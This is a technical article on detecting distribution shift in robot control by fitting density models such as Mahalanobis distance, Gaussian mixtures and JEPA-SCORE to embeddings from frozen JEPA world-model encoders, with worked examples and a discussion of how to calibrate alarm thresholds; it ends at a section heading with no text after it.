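# Detecting distribution shift with density models on frozen world-model features

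## Frozen world-model encoders and the kinds of shift they may reveal

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced a machine-learning system's training data and those in which it later operates. For example, Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, trained a controller to make a simulated two-legged robot walk using only camera images, then made the robot's torso three or five times heavier. The images looked almost the same because the extra weight didn't change the torso's outline or colour. The controller kept issuing commands suited to the old body, and the robot failed to walk.

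Zhao also built a monitor for such changes. A neural network turns each short window of images into a vector of numbers, and a simple density model (a statistical description of where the normal vectors lie) raises an alarm when a new vector is improbable. The density model was trained only on normal walking, but it still detected the heavier bodies, including some with masses that were not used to calibrate it.

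The vector is an *embedding*, and the network that produces it is a *frozen encoder*, meaning that its weights no longer change after training. Zhao's encoder is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the design behind many recent world models. A world model predicts how an environment will develop, often from the current state and an action, and a robot can use one to plan by trying out actions in the model before taking them. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a testing platform for world models, reports that even modest departures from the training conditions substantially degrade this planning, so an alarm would be useful. The shifts an alarm can detect depend on what information the encoder keeps from the image, which depends on how the encoder was trained.

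### Learning by predicting embeddings

A JEPA consists of an encoder and a predictor that learn together. In the version that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built for robot control, the encoder maps the camera image at time $t$ to an embedding $z_t$. The predictor takes $z_t$ and the robot's action $a_t$ and outputs a guess $\hat z_{t+1}$ at the next embedding. When the next image arrives, the encoder embeds that one too, and training adjusts both networks to shrink the gap

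$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 .$$

This loss has no pixel term. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain in *V-JEPA 2* that a model that must reproduce every pixel has to account for the unpredictable position of each leaf on a tree, whereas an embedding can represent the path of a moving object and leave out the foliage. This helps a monitor when the embedding leaves out irrelevant flicker, but the embedding might also leave out the only visible sign of a fault.

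The loss also has a useless solution, called complete collapse. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every image, the predictor can match it perfectly and the loss falls to zero. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes this from dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings still vary but only within a few dimensions. A monitor built on a completely collapsed encoder would be obviously broken. Dimensional collapse is worse because the monitor would appear to work but would miss any shift along a lost dimension.

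One common remedy is a slowly updated target encoder. V-JEPA 2 trains one copy of the encoder on the loss and uses a second copy to supply the targets. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first copy's past weights. A "stop-gradient" blocks the loss from adjusting the second copy directly, so training cannot simply move the predictions and targets towards each other.

Does this really prevent collapse? De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, worked out what happens near the collapsed state in a simplified, linear JEPA. Along each direction, agreement between prediction and target supplies a driving force $\gamma$, while the predictor's own scale and the covariance of the data supply a decay $\sigma$. A small departure from collapse grows or shrinks at a rate $\lambda$ that solves

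$$\lambda^2 + (\beta + \sigma)\lambda + \beta\sigma(1-\mu) = 0, \qquad \mu = \gamma/\sigma,$$

where $\beta$ is the speed at which the target encoder follows. If $\mu$ exceeds 1, the last term is negative, one root is positive and the direction grows. If $\mu$ is below 1, the direction dies out. No positive $\beta$ changes the sign of that last term, so in this model slow averaging sets the pace and cannot by itself rescue a direction that is dying. The number of directions with $\mu$ above 1 also caps how many dimensions the early representation can fill, which connects the theory to dimensional collapse. The team checked the predicted boundary in more than 800 training configurations on tabular data.

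The other remedy adds a penalty to the loss. Balestriero and LeCun proposed SIGReg, which pushes the embeddings of a training batch towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. Testing for this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto many random lines (1,024 in LeWorldModel) and compares the distribution along each line with an ordinary bell curve. The Cramér–Wold theorem justifies this approach, since it shows that two distributions that match along every line are identical. A constant output is penalised because it projects to a single point on every line instead of a bell curve. Balestriero and LeCun chose the Gaussian because they proved that, for a fixed total spread, it minimises the expected error of simple models that later use the embeddings for unknown tasks.

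That choice may help a monitor that fits Gaussians less than it appears to, because the penalty shapes the embeddings of the training data as a whole, and one machine's normal operation may occupy only a small, lopsided region of them. LeWorldModel also did worst in its simplest test environment, where Maes and colleagues suspect the data were too uniform to fill a high-dimensional Gaussian properly.

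*GURU* (2026), a system for automating engineering and operations work, compares the two remedies side by side. Training with averaged targets alone often collapsed, while the SIGReg variant trained stably. The model that scored best on the final task nonetheless used averaged targets, so stable training evidently does not guarantee more useful embeddings.

### Where the encoder comes from

LeWorldModel is trained entirely from scratch on recordings of one environment, including the actions. It is small, with about 15 million parameters, roughly 5 million of them in the encoder, which represents each image as a single vector of 192 numbers. Because the predictor receives the action, training somewhat encourages the encoder to keep information about whatever the action influences.

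Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, without action data, to predict the embeddings of hidden patches from the visible ones, using encoders of up to a billion parameters. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor that takes actions, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) observed in *V-JEPA 2.1* that the original loss covered only the hidden patches, so the embeddings of visible patches could encode global information instead of local detail. Applying the loss to both kinds of patch raised a standard measure of image segmentation from 22.2 to 33.8 but cut action-recognition accuracy from 72.8% to 62.5%. The team recovered most of the lost accuracy by applying the objective at several layers of the encoder. A detail of the training recipe can therefore determine whether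 fine spatial structure or overall motion is easier to read from the embedding, and this affects any monitor that uses the embedding.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes a third approach, using a frozen DINOv2 encoder that was pretrained on still images. It trains only the part that predicts the next embedding from past embeddings and actions. The embeddings cannot collapse because the encoder stays fixed during training, but this also means the robot's data cannot influence what information the encoder keeps.

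These encoders also differ in how much time one embedding covers. V-JEPA 2 embeds clips, while DINO-WM and LeWorldModel embed single images. A single image shows where a leg is but not how fast it is moving, so a monitor that scores these embeddings one at a time scores posture but not speed. Zhao's encoder takes a short window of observations, which seems more suitable when the suspected change is physical.

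### Why freeze it

Freezing the encoder suits the data operators have, which includes many recordings of normal operation but no examples of future faults. The natural tool for such data is a *one-class detector*, which needs only normal data.

A monitor that only reads embeddings also leaves the deployed controller unchanged, so it does not risk degrading the controller's performance. When Zhao instead fine-tuned the walker's controller for heavier bodies, its score on normal walking fell by about 20 points in one block of test episodes and 50 in another.

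It is also cheap, at least with a small encoder. Each check takes one pass through the network and a little arithmetic on the result, and a robot that already plans with a world model has computed the embedding anyway. (A billion-parameter video encoder that runs for the monitor's sake alone is another story.)

Another reason to freeze the encoder is that a density model fitted to last month's embeddings is meaningful only if the same image still produces the same embedding today. *AdaJEPA* (2026) instead describes a world model that keeps adapting during use, which nearly doubles planning success on object shapes absent from training. If such updates change the encoder, the density model needs refitting each time.

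What freezing cannot do is restore information that training discarded.

### Appearance, dynamics and visited states

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, write down how a camera image comes about in two short equations:

$$\text{image} = R(\text{state}, \text{look})$$

$$\text{next state} = F(\text{state}, \text{action})$$

The camera's mapping $R$ produces an image from the physical state and from appearance, such as colour or lighting, which has no effect on the physics. The dynamics $F$ determine the next state from the present state and the action. An appearance shift changes the appearance or $R$ itself. A dynamics shift, such as a heavier body or a slippery floor, changes $F$. The states visited can also change, for instance when a robot starts from an unfamiliar position. The central difficulty for a camera-based monitor is that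 the image does not depend directly on $F$, so changed dynamics are visible only in how the body then moves.

In *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026), a real robot arm pushed a box to a target and succeeded in 86.7% of runs. Success fell to 0% when a weight hidden inside the box moved its centre of mass, although the scene looked exactly as before. In a second condition, a cloth under half of the track changed the friction, and success fell to 3.3%. Both are dynamics shifts, but the cloth is visible before the arm moves, whereas the hidden weight can show only once the box begins to turn. The study tested control rather than detection. A monitor that detected the cloth might well be responding to its appearance, so the result would be little evidence that the monitor could detect hidden weights.

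The physics can also change while the behaviour stays the same. Zhao tried lower friction and doubled damping on the walker, and the controller still scored 935 and 976, against about 26 with the tripled torso mass. A simple nearest-centre rule on the embeddings classed these two cases as normal 98.9% and 99.6% of the time. This is a miss if the alarm is meant to detect worn joints, but not if it is only meant to detect when the robot fails to walk.

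The figure with the heavy torso scores 26 and is hardly walking, so its embeddings may be unusual simply because stumbling puts it in unusual postures. The encoder might produce much the same embeddings for a figure of normal weight that had tripped.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies a change in the starting state as a source of shift, and a change in the states visited afterwards as a consequence of something else, such as new dynamics or a controller that has learned new behaviour. An alarm from an embedding monitor does not show whether the change it detected is a source or a consequence.

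In their example of a mirrored camera, a robot at first starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but someone has mirrored the camera, so the image still shows "left" 70% of the time. The starting positions and the camera have both changed, but the distribution of images is the same, so no density model of single images could detect the shift, however good the encoder. The change becomes detectable only when the robot moves and the image moves the wrong way.

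An encoder can discard even a visible consequence of an action. Shi and colleagues consider two actions that lead from the same state to two distinguishable images. If the encoder gives both images the same embedding, the predictor can still be exactly right, so the training loss does not penalise the merger. They added a second task that does penalise it, recovering the action from the embeddings before and after it. In a block-pushing task with 24 different colour schemes, this raised planning success from 9.1% to 77.2%. They did not test detection, but such mergers would also hide some shifts from any density model that uses the embeddings. For example, a heavier body makes the same action lead to a different outcome, and the density model cannot detect this change if the encoder gives both outcomes the same embedding.

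Appearance shifts affect the embedding more directly, and the choice of encoder makes a large difference. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of objects in a similar block-pushing task. Planning performance collapsed with LeWorldModel but fell only moderately with DINO-WM, probably because of its broadly trained image features. An embedding that doesn't change when a block changes colour helps the planner, but it also keeps the monitor from detecting the new colour, which is a problem if someone needs to know about it.

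### Counting right and wrong alarms

Data are *in-distribution* (ID) if they come from the same conditions as the data used to fit the detector, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. Data can therefore be OOD even if the encoder was trained on similar data. For example, the million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2 surely include many scenes that would be OOD for a detector fitted to one warehouse.

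Suppose a detector gives five ID windows the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four windows from a shifted environment the scores 5, 6, 8 and 9, where a higher score means a less probable embedding. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of ID inputs that raise an alarm, and the *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of shifted inputs that do. With the alarm threshold at 6.5, one of the five ID windows and two of the four shifted windows raise an alarm, so the FPR is 20% and the TPR is 50%. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 leaves the FPR at 20% and raises the TPR to 100%.

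The *AUROC* is the probability that a random shifted input scores higher than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the shifted window scores higher in 18 of the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it doesn't show that one of the example's two thresholds misses half the shifted windows.

A high average can also hide poor detection of the hardest shifts. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) groups shifts by strength and tests a common score, the size of a frozen world model's prediction errors. On the weakest group in each setting, its AUROC is only 0.44 to 0.60. At 0.44, a shifted input scores as more normal than an unshifted one slightly more than half the time.

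## Turning a frozen embedding into a distance or density score

Zhao's monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each embedding from the frozen encoder to 64 numbers, then scores those with a density model. Many detectors average or rescale the encoder's output before scoring it. Each of these steps can discard information, so a shift that is obvious in the encoder's output may not affect the score.

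### From a window of images to one vector

Many current encoders are transformers, which cut an image into patches and output one vector, or *token*, per patch. A 256 × 256 image cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 256 tokens, but the density model takes a single vector. The usual solution is to average the tokens, which is called average pooling. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) average the token vectors of a whole text utterance before they score it.

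Averaging dilutes changes that affect only a few tokens. If a loose bolt moves one of the 256 tokens by 10 units and the others don't change, the mean moves by only 10/256, or about 0.04. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, used average pooling to look for manufacturing defects and suggested that small defects might need a better method. *SubspaceAD* (2026), a defect detector that needs only a few normal images, skips pooling and fits its model to the individual patch vectors, so a single odd patch can stand out.

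If the encoder embeds single images, as LeWorldModel and DINO-WM do, the embeddings must also be combined across time. Averaging them gives the same result whether the clip runs forwards or backwards, so it loses the direction of motion. Concatenating them keeps the order, but four LeWorldModel embeddings of 192 numbers make a vector of 768, and longer vectors need more data to fit. Zhao's encoder avoids this choice by taking the whole window as input.

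The designer also has to decide which layer of the encoder to use. Rippel and colleagues tried nine levels of an image classifier on photographs of manufactured goods. The AUROC rose from 0.603 at the first level to 0.967 at the seventh, then fell to 0.931 at the last. The final layer therefore isn't always the best, but choosing a layer by AUROC requires examples of defects, which the operator of a one-class detector usually doesn't have.

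Some detectors then divide each embedding by its length, leaving only its direction. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that in some image classifiers the abnormality score largely followed the length of the vector. Plain black or single-colour images often produced short vectors and so passed as normal. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) made the division adjustable by replacing the embedding $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ changes nothing, and $\beta=1$ gives every vector length one. They choose $\beta$ from ID data alone, which suits a one-class detector. With full normalisation, the detector cannot find a fault that changes only the length of the embedding.

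### The Mahalanobis distance

The simplest density model is a single Gaussian. Suppose the ID embeddings have $D$ numbers each, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The logarithm of the Gaussian density at a new embedding $z$ is

$$\log p(z) = -\tfrac12 (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) \;-\; \tfrac12 \log\det\Sigma \;-\; \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi .$$

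The last two terms are the same for every $z$. Ranking embeddings from most to least probable is therefore the same as ranking them by

$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

from smallest to largest. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Fitting the detector means computing one mean and one covariance matrix, with no further training.

The formula is easier to read along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that PCA finds by looking first for the direction of greatest variance, then for the greatest remaining variance, and so on. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the ID data along component $i$, and $y_i$ is how far the new embedding lies from the mean along it, then

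$$d^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures the deviation in each direction relative to the usual variation in that direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) used this form in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* to work out which components help detect anomalies.

Take embeddings with just two numbers, centred on zero, with variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean and the point (0, 1.5) is only 1.5 units away. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

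$$\frac{3^2}{4} = 2.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1.5^2}{0.25} = 9 .$$

For a two-dimensional Gaussian, 5% of in-distribution points have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 5.99. With the threshold there, a point 3 standard deviations from the mean in a direction where normal data hardly vary raises an alarm, because its squared distance is 9. A point 1.5 standard deviations out in a direction where normal data vary a lot has a squared distance of only 2.25, so it raises no alarm even though it is farther from the mean in Euclidean distance.

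The numbers in a real embedding are also correlated, which matters more than this example suggests. Two numbers might each stay within their normal range but stop rising and falling together. At the best level of their classifier, Rippel and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.829 with the ordinary distance to the mean, 0.851 after scaling each number by its own spread, and 0.967 with the full Mahalanobis distance, which also uses the correlations.

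The method began with labelled data. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) modelled an image classifier's features with a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. They scored a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. To justify this, they showed that Gaussians with a shared covariance lead to the same formula for class probabilities as the last layer of a standard classifier, so the classifier's features might plausibly follow such Gaussians. But the features don't have to follow them for the formula to hold, and real features often depart from them.

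Kamoi and Kobayashi then ignored the classes and fitted one Gaussian to all the embeddings. For a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested on photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.939 with or without the class means. They still used a network trained with labels, as did Rippel and colleagues. Barkley and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to unlabelled embeddings from self-supervised image encoders, so neither the encoders nor the scoring used labels. Zhao's walker detector also fits a single Gaussian to unlabelled embeddings, but takes them from a world-model encoder.

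### When normal data form clusters

A single Gaussian has only one centre, so it can give misleading scores when normal data form several clusters. For example, suppose a camera monitors a valve that is normally either fully open or fully shut. Along one direction of the embedding, the two settings form equal clusters centred on −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single Gaussian fitted to these data has mean 0 and variance 9.25. The squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, is 9/9.25, or about 0.97, at the cluster centres and 0 at the empty midpoint. A valve stuck half open would therefore look more normal than any valve in the training data, and any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag all the training data.

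A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) adds up several Gaussians:

$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k), \qquad s(z) = -\log p(z).$$

Here $\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$ is the density of component $k$, the weights $\pi_k$ sum to 1, and $s(z)$ is the abnormality score. With one component at each valve setting, the midpoint is about 33 million times less probable than either cluster centre. The determinants no longer cancel as they did for a single Gaussian, because each component has its own covariance. The score depends on how tightly packed and how common each cluster is, as well as on the distance to its centre.

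No direct formula gives the best mixture, because nobody knows in advance which component each embedding belongs to. *Expectation-maximisation* starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes the share of embedding $z_i$ that belongs to component $k$ under the current guess:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)} .$$

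The maximisation step refits each component using those shares as weights. For $n$ embeddings,

$$\pi_k = \frac1n\sum_i r_{ik}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{\sum_i r_{ik} z_i}{\sum_i r_{ik}}, \qquad \Sigma_k = \frac{\sum_i r_{ik}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top}{\sum_i r_{ik}} .$$

The fit to the training data never gets worse from one round to the next, but the procedure can end at a poor solution, so people usually run it from several starting points. A component can also shrink onto a single embedding, where its density grows without limit. Adding a small constant to each variance prevents this.

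The designer chooses the number of components. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tried a range of values for a driving monitor and chose between them with the Akaike information criterion, which weighs the fit to the data against the number of parameters. The criterion treats the embeddings as independent, but overlapping windows from one video are nearly identical, so it will probably favour too many components on such data. Zhao used a single Gaussian for the walker and 16 components for a second simulated robot, a running cheetah.

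### Too many parameters for the data

A covariance matrix in $D$ dimensions has $D(D+1)/2$ separate entries, because the entry for numbers $i$ and $j$ equals the entry for $j$ and $i$. The count grows quickly:

| Density model | Dimensions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, covariance only | 64 | 2,080 |
| 16-component GMM, full covariances | 64 | about 34,300 |
| One Gaussian, covariance only | 192 | 18,528 |
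| One Gaussian, covariance only | 1,280 | 819,840 |

The mixture's parameters are 16 covariance matrices, 16 means of 64 numbers each, and 15 free weights. Each component is also fitted to only a sixteenth of the data on average. If all 16 components shared one covariance matrix, as the classes do in Lee and colleagues' method, the total would fall to about 3,100 parameters, but every cluster would have the same shape.

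The Mahalanobis distance can be undefined when there is too little data. With 1,000 windows in 1,280 dimensions, the fitted data have zero variance in at least 281 directions, and the formula divides by that variance. A somewhat larger data set avoids the division by zero, but the estimated covariance matrix still overstates the largest variances and understates the smallest. New normal embeddings then look too far away in the low-variance directions and cause false alarms.

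*Shrinkage* counters this by mixing the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\rho)\,\hat\Sigma + \rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{D}\, I .$$

The trace $\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances, so the second term pulls every variance towards the average. Rippel and colleagues set $\rho$ with the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which uses the fitting data to estimate the value that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. Barkley and colleagues instead add a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, which raises every variance by $\lambda$.

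The most accurate covariance matrix isn't necessarily the best one for detection. In the two-dimensional example, shrinking with $\rho = 0.1$ changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to about 3.81 and 0.44. The score of the point (3, 0) rises from 2.25 to 2.36, but the score of (0, 1.5) drops from 9 to 5.14, below the alarm threshold of 5.99. Shrinkage mostly lowers the scores of deviations in low-variance directions. This corrects the scores if those variances were underestimated, but makes the detector less sensitive if they were accurate.

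### What PCA may discard

PCA reduces the parameter count more drastically by keeping only the components with the most variance. Cutting 1,280 dimensions to 64 removes more than 99% of the covariance entries. PCA can help a Mahalanobis detector only by dropping components, because rotating the embeddings onto all their principal components leaves every distance unchanged if the covariance is invertible.

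However, PCA keeps the directions along which normal data vary most, and a fault may not show up in those directions. In the two-dimensional example, the first axis carries 94% of the variance, so reducing to one dimension keeps that axis and drops the other. The point (0, 1.5), which had set off the alarm, then projects exactly onto the mean and scores 0.

Something similar happens with real networks. When Rippel and colleagues kept only the components that held 99% of the variance, the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.934, and at 95% it fell to 0.871. When they instead kept only the components with the last 1% of the variance, it was 0.961. About 16 of the 272 components, holding 0.01% of the variance, still gave an AUROC of 0.896.

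Kamoi and Kobayashi found the same split in a classifier with 512-number embeddings. The first nine components alone matched the full embedding's 94.1% accuracy in classifying images, while the other 503 reached only 20.5%. But the other 503 were better for detection, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881 for the first nine. This is probably because normal data barely vary in those directions, so even a small deviation is informative. But the variances in those directions are also the hardest to estimate from limited data.

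Both experiments used classifiers trained on labels. That training encourages features whose variance mostly separates the classes, so the pattern may be weaker in a JEPA. It also differs between classifiers. Janiak and colleagues found that detection worked well with only a few high-variance directions in some networks, required nearly all directions in others, and worked best with the low-variance directions in one. Zhao's heavy torsos evidently affected the 64 components the detector kept, perhaps because stumbling changes posture so much, but a slightly worn joint might not affect them.

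There is a middle way between keeping a direction's full statistics and dropping it. *SubspaceAD* fits PCA to normal patch vectors and then scores the part of a new vector that PCA leaves out:

$$r^2(z) = \lVert (z-\mu) - CC^\top (z-\mu)\rVert^2 ,$$

where the columns of $C$ are the kept components. With only the first axis kept, the point (0, 1.5) gets a residual of 2.25 and the point (3, 0) gets 0. The underlying model assigns one common variance to all the left-out directions, so it needs one number where a full covariance needs thousands. On its own, the residual misses any shift along the kept components, so a monitor for general use would want both scores.

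Rippel and colleagues argued that a network trained only on normal data is unlikely to represent combinations of features that never vary in those data, so they recommended encoders pretrained on large, varied image collections. By that argument, a small world model trained from scratch on one robot's normal recordings would be at a disadvantage. But their evidence concerns visible defects in photographs. The argument applies only weakly to dynamics shifts, because training a world model on actions favors representing motion in a way that training an image classifier does not.

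### Scores that do not assume a Gaussian

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new embedding to its closest ID embedding, or to the $k$-th closest to make the score less sensitive to a single odd example. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data. In the valve example, a half-open valve is far from every stored embedding and gets a high score. Storing and searching the embeddings takes memory and time. At four bytes per number, 100,000 embeddings of 1,280 numbers take up about 512 megabytes, compared with less than 7 for a covariance matrix. The basic version also uses Euclidean distance, so differences along high-variance directions can mask those along low-variance ones.

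A *one-class support vector machine* (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data instead of estimating a density. It maps the embeddings into a higher-dimensional space and finds the flat surface that separates most of them from the origin by the widest margin. A setting $\nu$ between 0 and 1 limits the fraction of training examples that can fall on the wrong side. The score is the signed distance from the surface to a new embedding.

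Rippel and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.781 from a one-class SVM and 0.952 from the Mahalanobis distance, using features from the same network on photographs of manufactured goods. They attributed the SVM's poor result to the low-variance directions. Their SVM compares embeddings by ordinary distance, so first rescaling every principal component to equal variance might close part of the gap.

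Keser and colleagues also tested a *normalising flow*, a neural network that learns an invertible map $g$ from the embeddings to a standard Gaussian. Because $g$ is invertible, the density at an embedding $z$ is easy to compute as the Gaussian density at $g(z)$ multiplied by the factor by which $g$ stretches or squeezes volume around $z$. A flow can fit curved shapes that a mixture would need many components to fit, but it requires training another network.

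### When training already makes the embeddings Gaussian

The SIGReg penalty of Balestriero and LeCun pushes the encoder itself towards a standard Gaussian. If it succeeded perfectly, the mean would be zero and the covariance would be the identity matrix, so

$$d^2(z) = z^\top I^{-1} z = \lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

If the embeddings followed a standard Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distance would be the length of the embedding, with no covariance to estimate. PCA would have no basis for ranking directions. Dividing each embedding by its length would make the score useless, since every embedding would get the same one. In practice, a fitted covariance is still worth having because one machine's normal embeddings may fill only a lopsided part of that Gaussian.

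Length can also be a misleading measure of normality. In $D$ dimensions, the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector has mean $D$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2D}$. For the 192 dimensions of LeWorldModel, the mean is 192 and the standard deviation is about 20, so nearly all normal embeddings lie in a thin shell and practically none lie near the centre. An all-zero embedding would have the highest density and a Mahalanobis distance of 0, even though no normal image produces anything like it.

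Barkley and colleagues built a second detector, ReSCOPED, to address this problem. It divides the squared slope of the log-density at $z$ by a measure of the log-density's curvature there. For a standard Gaussian, this ratio is $\lVert z\rVert^2/D$, which is close to 1 for typical embeddings. ReSCOPED then checks how common the value is among ID embeddings, so an unusually small or large ratio can raise the score. The ratio has no such simple formula for real embeddings, so a small diffusion model trained on those embeddings provides the slope and curvature.

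According to *Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), even when all normal embeddings are about equally probable, how strongly the encoder stretches its input still distinguishes rare inputs from common ones. Suppose the input is a single number, with 90% of the data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 1 and 2. An encoder that spreads its outputs evenly between 0 and 1 must give nine-tenths of that range to the common inputs and a tenth to the rare ones. Its slope is therefore 0.9 over the common inputs and 0.1 over the rare ones, which equals the density of the data.

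With many inputs and outputs, the Jacobian matrix $J_f(x)$ takes the place of the slope. It records how each number in the embedding changes when each pixel changes slightly, and its singular values $\sigma_k$ are the stretching factors along different directions. Balestriero and colleagues add up their logarithms:

$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \log \sigma_k\big(J_f(x)\big).$$

A high score means the input is probable, so a low score would trigger an alarm. The formula resembles the one for a normalising flow, with the encoder acting as the flow. Computing the score doesn't require fitting a density model afterwards.

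The derivation assumes a perfectly trained encoder with a high-dimensional embedding. The encoder can also give several inputs the same embedding, and the Gaussian requirement alone then determines only a combination of their densities, not each one. In tests on artificial data from a known Gaussian mixture, the correlation between JEPA-SCORE and the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. The evidence from real images is less precise. Handwritten digits and photographs of galaxies generally scored below everyday photographs, but those shifts are much larger than a heavier torso would cause.

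The more basic difficulty for a monitor is that JEPA-SCORE estimates the density of the encoder's training data. *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) applied it with DINOv2 to a standard set of small photographs. The lowest scores went largely to birds and planes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft, which are presumably rare among the web images that trained DINOv2. A monitor used where ostriches are normal would need them to score high. The score suits a monitor better when the encoder learned from the same machine's normal operation, as a world model trained from scratch may have done.

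Computing the Jacobian also takes a lot of computation. The usual method needs one backward pass through the network for each number in the embedding, which means 192 passes for LeWorldModel, whereas a Mahalanobis detector needs a single forward pass. Park and Um reduced the computation by approximating only about ten of the largest singular values. That was enough to steer an image generator towards rare pictures, but they did not use it to monitor a machine.

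*LeCellModel* (2026) applies the score to gene activity in single cells. Because cell data violate several of the theory's assumptions, it treats the score as a relative density and compares cells only with others of the same type. A monitor could also use a relative density, since an alarm needs only a reliable ranking and a threshold set on normal data.

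## Setting the alarm threshold at a fixed false-positive rate

The detector raises an alarm when an input's score exceeds a threshold. Operators usually set this threshold using only ID data. They keep some ID recordings, called the *calibration set*, out of the fitting, score them with the finished detector, and put the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. The FPR on future ID inputs should then be about 5%.

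Setting the threshold uses no shifted data, so it fixes the false-positive rate but leaves the true-positive rate unknown. A detector that gave every window a random score would also have a false-positive rate of 5%, but its true-positive rate would be only 5%.

Papers on OOD detection often describe the same threshold by the share of ID inputs that pass. *MahaVar* (2026), a variant of the Mahalanobis detector, sets the "true positive rate" to 95% on ID validation data. It counts ID inputs as the positives, so 5% of them raise an alarm.

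### Thresholds from a chi-square table

An older method needs no calibration set. If the embeddings follow the fitted Gaussian, their squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-square distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom, and a table gives the value that 5% of normal inputs exceed. The 5.99 in the earlier two-dimensional example is this value for $D = 2$. For the 64 dimensions of Zhao's walker detector, it would be 83.7.

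For 64-dimensional Gaussian embeddings, a threshold of 83.7 on the squared Mahalanobis distance gives a 5% false-positive rate if the fitted mean and covariance are accurate. Suppose we estimate them from 200 independent windows. Those windows have an average squared distance of 63.7, close to the theoretical value of 64. But new windows from the same distribution average 95.5, so most of them would raise a false alarm.

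The table also assumes Gaussian tails. *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails* (2026) considers data from a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian does. In two dimensions, with five degrees of freedom and an exactly known covariance, the table's 5% threshold gives an FPR of 6.4%, which is tolerable, but its 0.1% threshold gives 1.3%, thirteen times the target. The paper corrects for this by simulating the right cut-off for a given sample size and rescaling the theoretical one to match, but this still requires knowing how heavy the tails are.

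Rippel and colleagues tried the chi-square threshold on their photographs of manufactured goods. With a target FPR of 4.6%, the smaller of two image classifiers gave an FPR of 19.3% and the larger one 56.0%. The larger network ranked images better, with an AUROC of 0.971 against 0.932, even though its FPR was further from the target. Keeping only the components with 99% of the variance lowered the smaller network's FPR to 10.1%, but also lowered its TPR from 84.2% to 71.2%. For all these results, the team added altered copies of the training images to steady the covariance estimate. Without these copies, a target FPR of 0.3% produced false alarms on 99.8% of normal images.

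Setting the threshold at a percentile of held-out scores avoids both assumptions. If the covariance estimate is poor, the calibration scores are inflated in the same way as future normal scores, and the threshold rises with them. This method also works for a GMM, whose score has no such table.

### The conformal threshold

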